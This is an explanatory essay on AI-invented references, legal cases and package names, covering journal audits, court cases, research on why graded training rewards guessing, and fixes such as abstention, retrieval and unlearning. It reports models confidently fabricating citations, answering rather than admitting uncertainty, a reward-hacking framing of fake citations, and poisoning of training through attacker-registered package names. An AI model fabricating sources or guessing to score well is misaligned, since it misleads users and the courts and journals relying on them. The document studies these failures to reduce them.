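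In late 2025, Retraction Watch found at least 14 fake references in a World Bank paper on obesity trends. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI*, reported in June that a publication on AI by KPMG, another large consulting firm, was full of AI hallucinations.

For official reports, the client is often the closest thing to a publisher. The Australian government commissioned the Deloitte report, paid for it and put it on an official website, and it could have checked the references before paying or publishing. When a government writes its own report, there is no client, so someone inside has to check the references, and the responsibility returns to the people who sign the report. Many official reports also cite laws, internal documents and statistics that scholarly indexes don't cover, so a journal's software would leave more references for a person to look up.

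### Whether every invented reference matters

Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University and David Resnik of the US National Institutes of Health argued in a March 2026 paper that how much an invented reference matters depends on what it is used to support. Some references support a paper's scientific conclusions, and Hosseini says that these effectively function as data. Others only support background statements, such as that a disease is common. Removing an invented background reference does not affect the paper's results. On this view, Zhao and colleagues and the *Lancet* team counted serious and trivial cases together, and Hosseini told Retraction Watch that the audit was "simplistic".

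The usual reply is that nobody can have read a paper that doesn't exist, so an invented reference shows that the authors cited something without reading it. Readers then have reason to wonder what else they skipped. One commenter on the Retraction Watch article, who often reviews papers, said that such references leave "zero trust" in the rest of the paper. In a commentary published with the audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, argued that journals should retract any paper that contains a hallucinated reference, partly because this would make other authors more careful.

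The reply is mostly right about what we can infer from an invented reference, but there are exceptions. A feature in *Nature* (2026) describes a citation of work by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the citation gave the journal as *Nature* and its identifier did not lead to the preprint. Whoever cited it may never have read Cabanac's work. But researchers also use language models to format their bibliographies, so someone who had read the preprint could have produced the same citation. An invented reference is strong evidence that nobody checked the final list, and somewhat weaker evidence that nobody read the source.

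A paper's results can be true even if it cites a source that nobody read, because a laboratory can run a good experiment and write a careless introduction. Of the 2,810 papers in the *Lancet* audit, 2,564 had only one or two fabricated references. Topaz thinks many of these were honest mistakes, and that a correction is more proportionate when the references are incidental. He would retract papers whose conclusions depend on them, such as the urinary surgery article in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. That seems a better rule than automatic retraction, which would remove sound findings from the literature because of incidental references.

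Someone has to judge what each reference was for. This is often clearest in review articles, which summarize other people's research and so depend on their sources for almost everything they claim. Review articles also had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references than other papers in the audit. A journal that can check only some of its back catalogue by hand should probably start with review articles.

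Hosseini and Resnik's distinction matters much less before publication, because an author can correct a manuscript in minutes and an editor can ask for a real reference without first deciding how important the invented one is. But if the author deletes the invented reference and keeps the claim it supported, the paper will pass the next check with no better evidence for that claim. The editor therefore has to ask what evidence supports the claim, since a lookup only shows whether the listed references exist.

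## The case for fixing the model

Judges, chatbot operators, registries and journal editors all deal with invented items after a model has written them. If the model had named a real item or answered "I don't know," they would have had nothing to catch. On this view, every other safeguard responds to a fault that a fairly small number of companies could reduce in the models themselves.

A better model would also help people whom the other safeguards miss. Someone who privately asks a chatbot for medical papers has no editor to check them, and a customer who accepts an invented refund deadline never goes to a tribunal. Both would see less invented information without having to do anything.

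How much developers can do depends on why models invent things. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, published the best-known explanation in September 2025 and revised it for *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They trace some of the problem to the first stage of training and some to the way developers grade the finished model.

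### Why true training text is not enough

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers fit a *base model* to an enormous body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that base models can be expected to write falsehoods even if every sentence in that text is true.

The proof compares writing statements with sorting them into true and false. In the sorting test, half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are plausible errors picked at random. A base model can be used to sort them because it gives every statement a probability. If there are 1,000 possible errors, a statement is accepted as true when the model gives it a probability above 1 in 1,000.

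Each error makes up 1/2,000 of the test, since the errors fill half of it. Accepting one by mistake therefore adds 1/2,000 to the model's failure rate at sorting. But the rule accepts an error only if the model would write it more than once in 1,000 statements, so the same mistake adds at least twice as much to its failure rate at writing. A similar argument covers true statements that the rule wrongly rejects. The result is:

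error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

V and E are the numbers of valid and false statements, and V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often statements above the cut-off occur in the model's output and in the training text. Pretraining brings these two frequencies closer together, so δ is usually small too. When both terms are small, a model that misclassifies 10% of the test statements should write falsehoods at least about 20% of the time. In this sense, writing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from false ones.

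Correct spellings are easy to tell from errors because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so a model can only memorize them. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate on facts like these should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in training. The idea comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. A naturalist who has caught many species only once can infer that many others are still uncaught. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound is lower by δ and some other corrections, which total about one percentage point for a billion training examples.

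This floor is a poor explanation for invented references, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in the *Nature* version. Authors publicize their work, so a paper's title usually appears several times, on a personal page, in a CV and in other papers' reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Niimi's result fits this explanation. GPT-4.1 was reliable only on very widely cited papers, so appearing twice in the training data is evidently not enough for a model to reproduce a reference reliably.

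Invented references are easier to fix than invented company policies, because the facts were in the training text and a better model, or a search, could recover them. A rule on a company's internal page may appear nowhere in the training text, so the model's maker can only train it to decline to answer or to rely on documents that the company supplies.

Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. The proof applies to base models, which imitate their training text, and developers train these models further before release. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate.

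### Why grading rewards a guess

Further training reduces falsehoods, but developers then compare models on benchmarks that mostly count right answers. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give it fewer points than an answer with factual errors.

They propose stating a penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, where t is how confident the model should be before it answers. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 version misprints this as 2.)

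Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right about a citation, and it scores 1 point for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Its expected score for answering is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it does better by abstaining. It should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%. If wrong answers score 0 instead, the expected score for answering is 0.6, and the model should guess even when it has only a 1% chance of being right.

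Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns give each model's score under the two ways of scoring, and show how much the choice between them matters.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions, no penalty | Points per 100 questions, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −209.8 |
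| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −46.4 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as the other model. With the penalty for wrong answers, it scores much lower, and a model that never answered would score higher than both.

The argument about incentives is convincing, but it may blame public benchmarks too much. A company can use whatever scoring it likes in its own training. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though abstaining lowered its accuracy, so leaderboard rank evidently isn't all it considers. Kalai and colleagues also haven't tested whether developers would produce more reliable models if the leaderboards changed.

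Besides benchmarks, the ratings of answers that developers use to train models can also create bad incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that an invented citation looks just as good as a real one to a rater who doesn't check it. Checking is expensive, so most training pipelines don't include it. If this is an important cause of invented citations, penalties on exam questions won't be enough, and developers will have to look up the citations in the answers they reward.

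### Teaching a model to abstain

Some developers directly reward models for abstaining. *EARS* (2026) describes one such method, Abstain-R1, which trains a model to decline requests that lack necessary information and to ask for what is missing.

A cheaper method leaves the model unchanged and asks it the same question twice. If the two answers disagree, the system replies "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It reduced wrong answers but also lowered all four models' accuracy (GPT-5's fell from 49% to 42%), so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a one-point penalty for errors, the method improved every model's score, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

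Stating the penalty helped even without the check. GPT-5 scored 0.18 when it was told that graders would deduct a point per error, and 0.05 when they deducted the point without telling it. But the models were still overconfident. With stated penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check and would have done better by abstaining every time.

Asking a model the same question twice and comparing the answers catches only errors that change between answers. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can repeat a widely memorized misconception consistently and confidently. Invented package names often recur too. In the 2024 package study, many came back every time the researchers repeated the prompt, so comparing two answers would not have caught them.

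A model that abstains more often doesn't necessarily abstain on the right questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, first with the correct option present and then with a wrong one in its place. With the correct option present, abstention ranged from 0.0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. The Gemini models abstained on about 6% of the questions and the Claude models on 36% to 49%. Removing the correct option should have made abstention much more common, but it rose by only 5 percentage points on average, and the change was statistically clear for just two models.

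This is a demanding test, since a model can't notice that the right answer is missing unless it knows that answer. Still, the rates seem to depend much more on how readily each model answers in general than on the particular question. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small open models. Those that most often declined questions about concepts that don't exist also tended to decline questions about real ones.

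The wording of the question matters too. In *PhantomBench*, six models treated a nonexistent concept as real 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant, but only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* existed and still got a false answer. Asking a model to confirm its own citation is better than nothing, but a 16% failure rate is far too high for a court filing.

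Developers also need reliable grades for training. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that graders may mark a valid answer wrong because the answer key doesn't list that form of it. Similarly, a model could lose points for citing a real paper that the grader's index lacks, and would then learn to avoid citing obscure work.

### How often newer models invent references

Topaz and colleagues' test of 26 models without web search is the most useful recent measurement. They ran it in April and July 2026, and the newest model they tested came out in May, so the results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

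Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invention, at 10.2% of all responses, partly because it declined 52.1% of the time. It invented 21.3% of the references it did give. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never declined and invented only 13.0%. Topaz and colleagues sampled the models unevenly, so small differences mean little, but Opus 4.8 clearly wasn't declining only in the cases where it would have been wrong. Only one other model, Claude Haiku 4.5, declined more than 3% of the time.

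Three of the best models found real papers about equally often and differed greatly in how well they described them.

| Model | Real paper with a working identifier (all responses) | Authors correct (among those papers) | Every checked detail correct (all responses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

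No model did better than Opus 4.6 on the last measure. Small models did much worse, and Mistral's Ministral 3B invented 98.4% of its references.

These rates may be higher than in everyday use, because 50 of the 69 passages were published with an invented reference, and some of those may make claims that no real paper supports. The models rarely reproduced the published invention, though, and usually made up a different one.

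Many of the errors in author lists look avoidable. Topaz and colleagues gave full credit to a reference that listed the first author correctly and then "et al.", and the models usually got the first author right. Giving only that name and "et al." would have avoided most of these errors without refusing to answer. For references, this partial abstention seems more promising than a flat refusal, because a correct title and first author are enough to find the paper.

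### Letting the model search

With retrieval, the model doesn't have to rely on memory. Topaz and colleagues suggest that the system insert the whole reference from a database, so the model never has to fill in the co-authors.

Early commercial products fell well short of this. Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools that search a case-law database before answering, and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of responses, according to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* They counted any response that was false or cited a source that didn't support it, so these figures are not rates of invented cases. The products date from 2024, so the figures are now useful mainly as a warning against assuming that a database solves the problem.

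A newer system did well on a narrower task. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant that searches both its own document collection and the web. Its developers asked it about 100 papers that don't exist, giving a made-up identifier for 80 of them and only a description for the rest. With all three language models tested, the assistant never cited a document missing from its collection. Two of the models correctly refused in 98% and 100% of cases. The third, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, did so in at least 72%, but it often stopped without answering, after an average of ten searches.

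For comparison, when Topaz and colleagues tested OpenAI's two gpt-oss models without search, the models invented 78.6% and 89.2% of their references. Retrieval can't be credited with the whole gap, because *MuninAI* measured whether a model would accept someone else's invention, while Topaz and colleagues measured whether it would make up its own.

Retrieval also works only if the model searches and then uses the results. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that 93.8% of the links cited by GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, came from its search results. The other 6.2% came from elsewhere, perhaps the model's memory, though some of those links may well have worked. When a search finds nothing, the model again has an incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that grading answers only as right or wrong rewards guessing whether or not the model has a search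 tool.

The maker of a customer-service chatbot's model can train it to stick to the documents it receives, but only the chatbot's operator, such as an airline, can supply the current refund policy. Even with a better model, the operator is still responsible for keeping those documents correct.

### Unlearning invented package names

Invented package names can be fixed more directly, because a program can check each name against a registry and use the result as a training signal. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) trained two small, open DeepSeek coding models this way.

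The method has the model write code for a task and list the packages it needs. A program then checks each name against a saved copy of PyPI's package list. Further training makes the invented names less likely and the real ones more likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the model wrote before. An early version didn't constrain the rest of the text, and the model's coding got much worse. Once a prompt stops producing invented names, the model rephrases it and the cycle starts again.

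In one example, the model at first favoured two invented packages when asked for a Python web framework. During training, their probability fell towards zero, while the probability of `uvicorn`, a suitable real package, rose to near certainty.

| | 7-billion-parameter model | 16-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Invented share of package names, before | 21.2% | 27.8% |
| Invented share of package names, after | 2.6% | 6.1% |
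| Average coding score, before | 67.0% | 77.4% |
| Average coding score, after | 68.6% | 73.2% |

The smaller model lost no coding ability on average, while the larger one lost about four points. Without the rewriting, the smaller model still invented 10.7% of names, compared with 3.9% after six rounds in the same experiment.

The test was easier than the 88% reduction suggests. Spracklen and colleagues trained on 20 prompts, chosen because they produced many invented package names, and tested on 40 rewordings of those prompts. The fix worked on reworded prompts, but the study didn't test it on new programming tasks. They also couldn't afford to try it on a leading model. The leading models of 2026 invent package names much less often to begin with, so there is less to gain, and a four-point loss in coding ability would be hard to accept.

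The method also has a security weakness, which Spracklen and colleagues call *oracle poisoning*. Because the method treats any name in the registry as valid, if an attacker has already registered an invented name, the training makes the model recommend it more often, and nothing in the process reveals the mistake. The researchers therefore want developers to use a copy of the registry checked for such packages.

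This would affect few names now, since outsiders had registered only about 1% of those on Churilov's list after six months. But a single malicious name could do a lot of damage if training made a popular model recommend it regularly. Checking the list first seems well worth the effort, particularly since a developer has to do it only once per training run.

Some invented names remain even without an attacker. *PackMonitor* (2026) reviews earlier methods and concludes that retrieval and extra training both reduce invented package names but don't eliminate them. It proposes monitoring the names while the model is writing. Spracklen and colleagues don't offer unlearning as a replacement for such checks, but unlearning still works when a developer runs the model without a checker.

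### Lower rates, more use and less checking

A model can produce more invented references even if it invents them at a lower rate. If the rate falls from 20% to 2% but people ask for 20 times as many references, the number of invented ones doubles.

A 2023 study by Walters and Wilder found that GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 only 18%. Yet the share of biomedical papers with a fabricated reference rose about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026, according to the *Lancet* audit. More authors were using the models, and presumably for more of their work.

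That growth can't continue indefinitely. Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate that, by the end of 2025, 89% of new biomedical papers showed signs of a language model's help. Authors can still use the models for more of each paper, but few have yet to start using them. If the models keep improving, the number of invented references in biomedicine should eventually fall. The decline may come later in fields where use is still spreading.

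People may also check less as errors become rarer. A lawyer who has looked up 200 citations without finding a fake will probably be tempted to skip the next one. Suppose a model invents 20% of its references and its users, who know this, check nine out of ten. If every check works, 2% of all references are inventions that get through. If a new model invents only 2% but its users check just one in ten, 1.8% get through, almost as many as before despite the tenfold improvement in the model. These numbers are made up, and real users might relax much less.

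Models are still worth fixing despite both objections, because with the same amount of use and checking, a model that invents less does less harm. But the objections are good reasons to keep the other safeguards when a better model comes out. Another reason is that makers can't repair every copy already in use. People can keep running a downloaded model for years, and a later release with fewer inventions helps only those who switch to it.

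## How people and institutions come to treat an invented item as real

Before anyone acts on an invented item, it has often got past colleagues, supervisors, judges or editors, any of whom could have looked it up. Each had some reason to think it was real, and the best safeguard depends largely on that reason.

### Real parts in an invented whole

Many invented items look right because most of their parts are real. The invented case *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* has a name similar to that of a real one, which UNC Law Library identifies as *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings*, a 2008 case from a New York federal court. The two are unrelated, but a lawyer who vaguely remembered a *Varghese v. China* case would have been remembering a real one.

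Invented references, such as GPT-4.1's marketing article, combine real parts in the same way. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in *Nature*, annotates another invented reference, to a supposed 2022 article by Schleider, Abel and Weisz on single-session mental-health treatments. Schleider does study such treatments and has published with both Abel and Weisz.

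Knowing the field doesn't help much here and may even hurt, since only a reader who knows Schleider's work would find the reference so fitting.

The reference's identifier leads nowhere, but that alone is weak evidence that the reference is invented. Naddaf and Quill also describe an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews with 176 references. Nearly 20% of the references matched no real research, and 45% of the rest contained errors, often in the identifier. A reader therefore has to look for the work itself, which supports both the view that signers should look up references and the view that publishers should. It also supports fixing the model, since only a change to the model can make invented references less plausible.

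### An invented case from a web search

People also accept an item because of where they found it. The Crown Prosecution Service brings most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales. On 21 April 2026 one of its senior prosecutors decided to continue prosecuting a boy, now 14, for something he had allegedly done at 11. Her written record cited *R v J*, supposedly a 2024 Court of Appeal judgment, three times. A Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later.

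According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), the CPS disclosed the record on 7 October, and the boy's lawyers then found that *R v J* did not exist. For more than five months, the invented case had been part of the official reasons for prosecuting him, and apparently no one outside the CPS had seen it.

The prosecutor said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real 2009 decision of the House of Lords. The boy's lawyers answered that the legal principles she had listed were not in that case either. Rose (2026) reports in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference to the outcome, which depended on whether the principles themselves were wrong in law. The boy's barrister accepted that several were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected her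 criticisms of the others.

A reader who already accepts a rule has little reason to look up the case cited for it, which may also explain how *R v J* got past the Chief Crown Prosecutor.

The judgment doesn't mention AI. Bot Mutiny cites a *Guardian* report that the case came from an AI answer during an internet search, and the CPS blamed "conducting legal research using the internet". If the *Guardian* is right, the prosecutor may not have realised she was using AI. The CPS says its policy keeps AI out of legal decisions and requires human checks for accuracy. That policy works only when people recognise AI output, and a generated answer on a search page is easy to mistake for an ordinary search result.

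The High Court had already said in June 2025, in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, that lawyers are as responsible for information from an internet search as for AI research. By that standard, the prosecutor should have looked up the case regardless of where the citation came from.

Supporters of operator liability could argue that the search company should be liable too, since it benefits from people's trust in its search page. That argument is weaker than in *Moffatt* because Air Canada knew its own fares, whereas a search company doesn't maintain the law reports.

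### People who assume that somebody else checked

A document gains credibility each time a qualified person passes it on, even if none of them has checked it. In another 2026 case, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) admitted that it had cited two nonexistent decisions in opposing appeals against extradition to Romania. According to Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026), the decisions first appeared in the CPS's written grounds, and a junior barrister then repeated them in a second document. The court had both documents when it considered whether the appeals could go ahead, and nobody noticed that the decisions did not exist.

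The junior barrister later questioned the two cases, shortly before the appellants did, according to Legal Futures. The CPS then reviewed 78 cases handled by the lawyer responsible, found no similar problems and judged the lawyer's work otherwise good. That may be why nobody checked the two cases sooner, since people are least likely to check the work of a colleague who is usually right.

American federal courts often require lawyers from other states to work with local counsel, a lawyer admitted to practise there, so in principle a second lawyer reviews every brief. In a Delaware case described in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the local lawyer said he had received a brief with AI-generated authorities at the last minute, though he took responsibility for it. The judge found that all three lawyers had broken conduct rules but sanctioned only the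 other two, for $3,000. Sparing him seems fair, but a lawyer who gets a brief just before the deadline can't do much checking, and Peter LoDuca, who had more time in *Mata*, didn't check either.

Judges sometimes repeat invented citations in their orders. American trial judges often sign orders drafted by the winning side's lawyer. In Georgia, Nimat Shahid asked a court to reopen her divorce. Her husband's lawyer cited two fictitious cases in reply, and the trial court refused her request in an order that relied on the same two cases.

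In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Judge Watkins (2025) wrote for the state's Court of Appeals that the order "purports to have been prepared by" the husband's lawyer. The court did not determine who had put the fictitious cases in it. Shahid had pointed them out in her appeal. The lawyer's brief did not address the point, and 11 of its 15 citations were also fictitious or irrelevant. The lawyer cited one fictitious case to support a demand that Shahid pay the husband's legal fees. The court fined the lawyer $2,500, the most it could impose.

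The husband also argued that the appeals court could not review the trial judge's findings because Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the hearing. This argument is normally strong because appeals courts presume that a trial court followed the law unless the record shows otherwise. Watkins held that two nonexistent cases overcame the presumption, cancelled the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. If Shahid's side had not looked up the cases, the presumption would have protected the order.

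The Georgia judges cancelled a decision because of invented cases and the English judges let one stand, but the two rulings are closer than they look. The English court could test each of the prosecutor's legal principles for itself. The Georgia court had nothing to review, because it had no transcript and the order rested on two cases that did not exist.

All of this supports requiring the signer to check, because a lookup by any one of these people would have exposed the fakes. But it also shows that adding signatures doesn't necessarily add checks, because later signers may take the earlier signatures as evidence that someone has already looked.

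### Two judges who withdrew their opinions

An error in a judge's opinion can spread further than one in a brief, because other lawyers and judges may rely on the opinion. On 30 June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. The company's lawyers wrote to him on 22 July with a list of mistakes, reported in ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. Neals had cited three decisions to support letting the lawsuit continue, but the court had dismissed the complaint in each. He had also quoted sentences that weren't in the decisions he cited, and attributed two invented statements to the defendants. Most of these errors misrepresented real sources rather than citing nonexistent cases.

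Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. By then, lawyers in another securities lawsuit had already cited it to support their clients. They agreed to withdraw the citation after their opponents pointed out some of the errors. Checking that the opinion existed would not have helped them, because it was real and the errors were in its contents. Damien Charlotin told The Washington Times (2025) that the systemic damage is "immensely worse when a judge does it".

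Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, had a similar problem the same month. On 20 July he paused a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. The Washington Times reported that his order referred to nonexistent state law, parties who were not in the case and declarations nobody had filed in it. He replaced the order three days later, after the state's lawyers asked him to clarify it.

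Neither judge explained himself publicly until October, when Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked them to. Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against a policy that Neals's staff had until then been told only verbally. Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public documents in the case. Both wrote that their drafts normally go through several reviews, including citation-checking software, but that this time an early draft had gone onto the public docket by mistake.

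If they are right, the reviews never took place. An unreviewed opinion looks the same on the docket as a reviewed one, so the lawyers who cited Neals's opinion could not tell whether it had been reviewed. Neither judge explained how an unfinished draft came to be filed.

Neals now has a written policy that forbids his staff to use generative AI for research or drafting. Wingate requires a second clerk to review every draft, and his staff must attach a Westlaw printout of each cited case to the final version. Wingate's rule seems the better protection because a clerk can't print a case that doesn't exist, and the judge can easily see whether a printout is missing. The printouts also make false quotations easier to catch. Neals's ban depends on staff recognising AI when they use it, and he noted that common research tools now contain AI that users can't avoid. That may be how the CPS prosecutor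 came across *R v J*.

Both judges took the faulty documents off the public docket so that nobody would rely on them, but this also kept the public from seeing what had gone wrong. Grassley (2025) asked Neals whether he would restore the opinion to preserve "a transparent history". Mississippi's attorney general attached Wingate's original order to her own filing, which kept a copy on the docket.

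### *Varghese* in the legal databases

In *Mata*, Judge Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his own, with a watermark warning readers not to cite or quote it as legal authority. But Westlaw and Lexis both added the full text to their databases and hyperlinked the citations inside it, which led to other fake cases. A lawyer using either database to check whether *Varghese* was real could then have found the invented opinion there.

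UNC Law Library's account comes from a librarian who was watching both sites that night and emailed contacts at the databases the next morning. Within a few days the two companies had replaced the fake opinion's text with an image and added disclaimers. Readers could still see what ChatGPT had written but could no longer search it or follow its links.

Both companies now label decisions that discuss such citations. Westlaw warns in a note of unverified citations "likely generated by AI tools used by a party or counsel", and says it has kept them in the text without links. Lexis is introducing a notice about "unverifiable citations that may be invalid", marked with a pink triangle and a red exclamation mark. It plans to let users jump to the first suspect citation and see what is wrong with it. The change should also stop a fake case's citation from linking to the real case with the same volume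 and page number, which has sometimes happened in both databases.

By 5 June 2026, Lexis had labelled 889 decisions and Westlaw 797. Charlotin's database listed 1,058 American cases at the start of June, so some cases may be unlabelled, although the three collections may not cover the same courts.

The labels seem to work, at least for the fake case *Varghese*. Other courts have cited *Mata* 289 times by Lexis's count, but only the Fifth Circuit has cited *Varghese* itself, as a warning in *Fletcher*.

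This is good evidence that whoever maintains a record can stop an invented item from spreading through it. The databases had an easy case, though, because Castel had already said that *Varghese* was fake. In most of the decisions they label, a judge has likewise identified the false citations. When a judge unknowingly relies on an invented case, as the trial court did in *Shahid*, the decision contains no such warning. Westlaw also words its label to blame a party or a lawyer, which wouldn't fit that situation.

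### Works that exist only in other papers' reference lists

Google Scholar, which has no editors, can give an invented work its own entry. According to Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the search engine collects scholarly papers, extracts their reference lists and tries to match each reference to a document it already has. When it finds no match, it may create an entry from the reference alone, marked "[CITATION]". The entry has no abstract and usually no link to a text, but it shows how many papers cite the work.

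Such entries have a legitimate purpose, since many real works exist only in print or are outside Google Scholar's coverage. Tay's own blog posts, for example, have entries because scholars have cited them. But an invented work gets the same kind of entry as a real book that nobody has scanned.

Tay describes a nonexistent paper on education with 43 citations. Its supposed authors are real and have written on similar subjects. Some of the papers citing it are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so a person may have made the original mistake by confusing two real works. Tay is cautious about this explanation because the citing papers come from poor sources and their dates may be wrong.

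When he asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, he got a reply that it existed, pointing to another journal's web page that merely cited it. The paid version sometimes identified the fake by finding a social media post that exposed it, but its answers varied with the wording of the question. Giving a model a search tool therefore doesn't fully solve the problem, because the search can return other people's citations of the invented work. Library software can add to the confusion by turning a reference into what looks like a catalogue record, from which a reader can order a copy.

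Zhao and colleagues measured the share of references that have no trace beyond citations in Google Scholar. That share rose steeply from 2024 in all four collections they studied, though some of these works are real but unindexed.

The researchers worried that a single citing paper might be enough to create an entry for an invented work, so they accepted a citation-only work as real only if it had at least three citations. Tay's nonexistent paper, with 43, would have passed. The researchers' estimate for 2025 therefore leaves out any invented references that other authors have copied often enough to reach that threshold.

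Naddaf and Quill describe how the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac discovered the garbled reference to his work. Google Scholar alerted him that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. He was surprised, because he studies fabricated papers, not dentistry, and he didn't recognise the publication. He reported the reference in January 2026 on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research, and in March the journal corrected it to cite his real preprint.

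Brett Duane, one of the dental paper's authors, said the team had used ChatGPT to help find references and had "independently reviewed and verified" them all. He said this reference was a corrupted version of a ChatGPT suggestion that had got in by accident during drafting. If so, the authors checked their references but not the final published list, much as the draft that reached the docket had not gone through Neals's usual reviews. Checking is most useful on the final version, which is the one publishers screen.

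Index makers can also do something about citation-only entries. According to Tay, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear to show only references that they can match to a work they hold. If Google Scholar did the same, real print-only works would become harder to find. A clear warning on each entry, which Tay suggests, would do much less harm. The argument for barriers in package registries is similar, because in both cases whoever keeps the record decides how easily an invented name can become an entry.

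### Who notices

The people who exposed these items were mostly not the people whose job was to check them.

| Item | Who let it through | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| *R v J* | The prosecutor and a Chief Crown Prosecutor | The boy's lawyers |
| Two cases in the Romanian extradition appeals | The CPS, a junior barrister and the court | The junior barrister, then the appellants |
| Two cases in *Shahid v. Esaam* | The trial judge | The wife's side |
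| False quotations and outcomes in Neals's opinion | The judge's staff | The defendants' lawyers |
| Nonexistent law and parties in Wingate's order | The judge's staff | The state's lawyers |
| The garbled reference to Cabanac's work | The authors and the journal | Cabanac |

Apart from the junior barrister, everyone in the last column had a personal or professional interest in the item being wrong. Opposing lawyers look up citations because a bad one helps their client, and Cabanac looked because the reference had his name on it. These cases can't show how often people check in general, since they include only items that somebody caught. But they suggest that AI output is more likely to be checked in a lawsuit than in most other settings, because a lawsuit usually involves an opponent who is willing to pay for the search.

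A journal article has no opposing party to check its references. Tay cites a 2003 estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read the original, and the rest probably copy the reference from another paper's list. Few invented references will reach someone like Cabanac. Zhao and colleagues found that the authors named in them were 22.2% less likely than those in real references to match anyone's publication record, and a made-up author can't receive an alert. This makes the case for screening by publishers stronger than the case for a similar duty on courts, where the other side already checks citations.

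## What changes when software acts without a person

The people who let invented items through at least had time to catch them. *R v J* was in a prosecution file for months, and the boy's lawyers could still look it up before the High Court ruled. An agent can name a package and install it within seconds, without anyone having to read the name first.

A developer who copies an install command from a chatbot briefly sees the package name. They may notice an odd spelling, or search for the package, find nothing and give up. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) describes this brief look as an incidental safeguard that coding agents remove.

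The speed also makes later corrections less useful. When npm removes a malicious package, it protects people who would have installed it later, but not an agent that has already installed it.

### A package name in copied instructions

Agents can learn new tasks from *skills*, downloadable files of written instructions. On 17 October 2025, someone added 47 skills written by a language model to a public collection on GitHub. At least two included instructions to run an npm package called `react-codeshift`, which didn't exist. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen explains the name as a blend of two real packages for rewriting code, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

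By January 2026 the name was in 237 repositories (collections of a project's files). Nearly all of them trace back to direct copies of the original collection. One user had copied it into more than 30 of their own repositories, and another version was in Japanese. None of the 237 was a major project, so the number reflects how easily people copy files on GitHub more than how many of them trusted the name.

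Copying also means that the model's maker can't remove the name by fixing the model. After a model invented `react-codeshift` once, any agent that loaded the file could run the command, even if its own model would never have invented the name.

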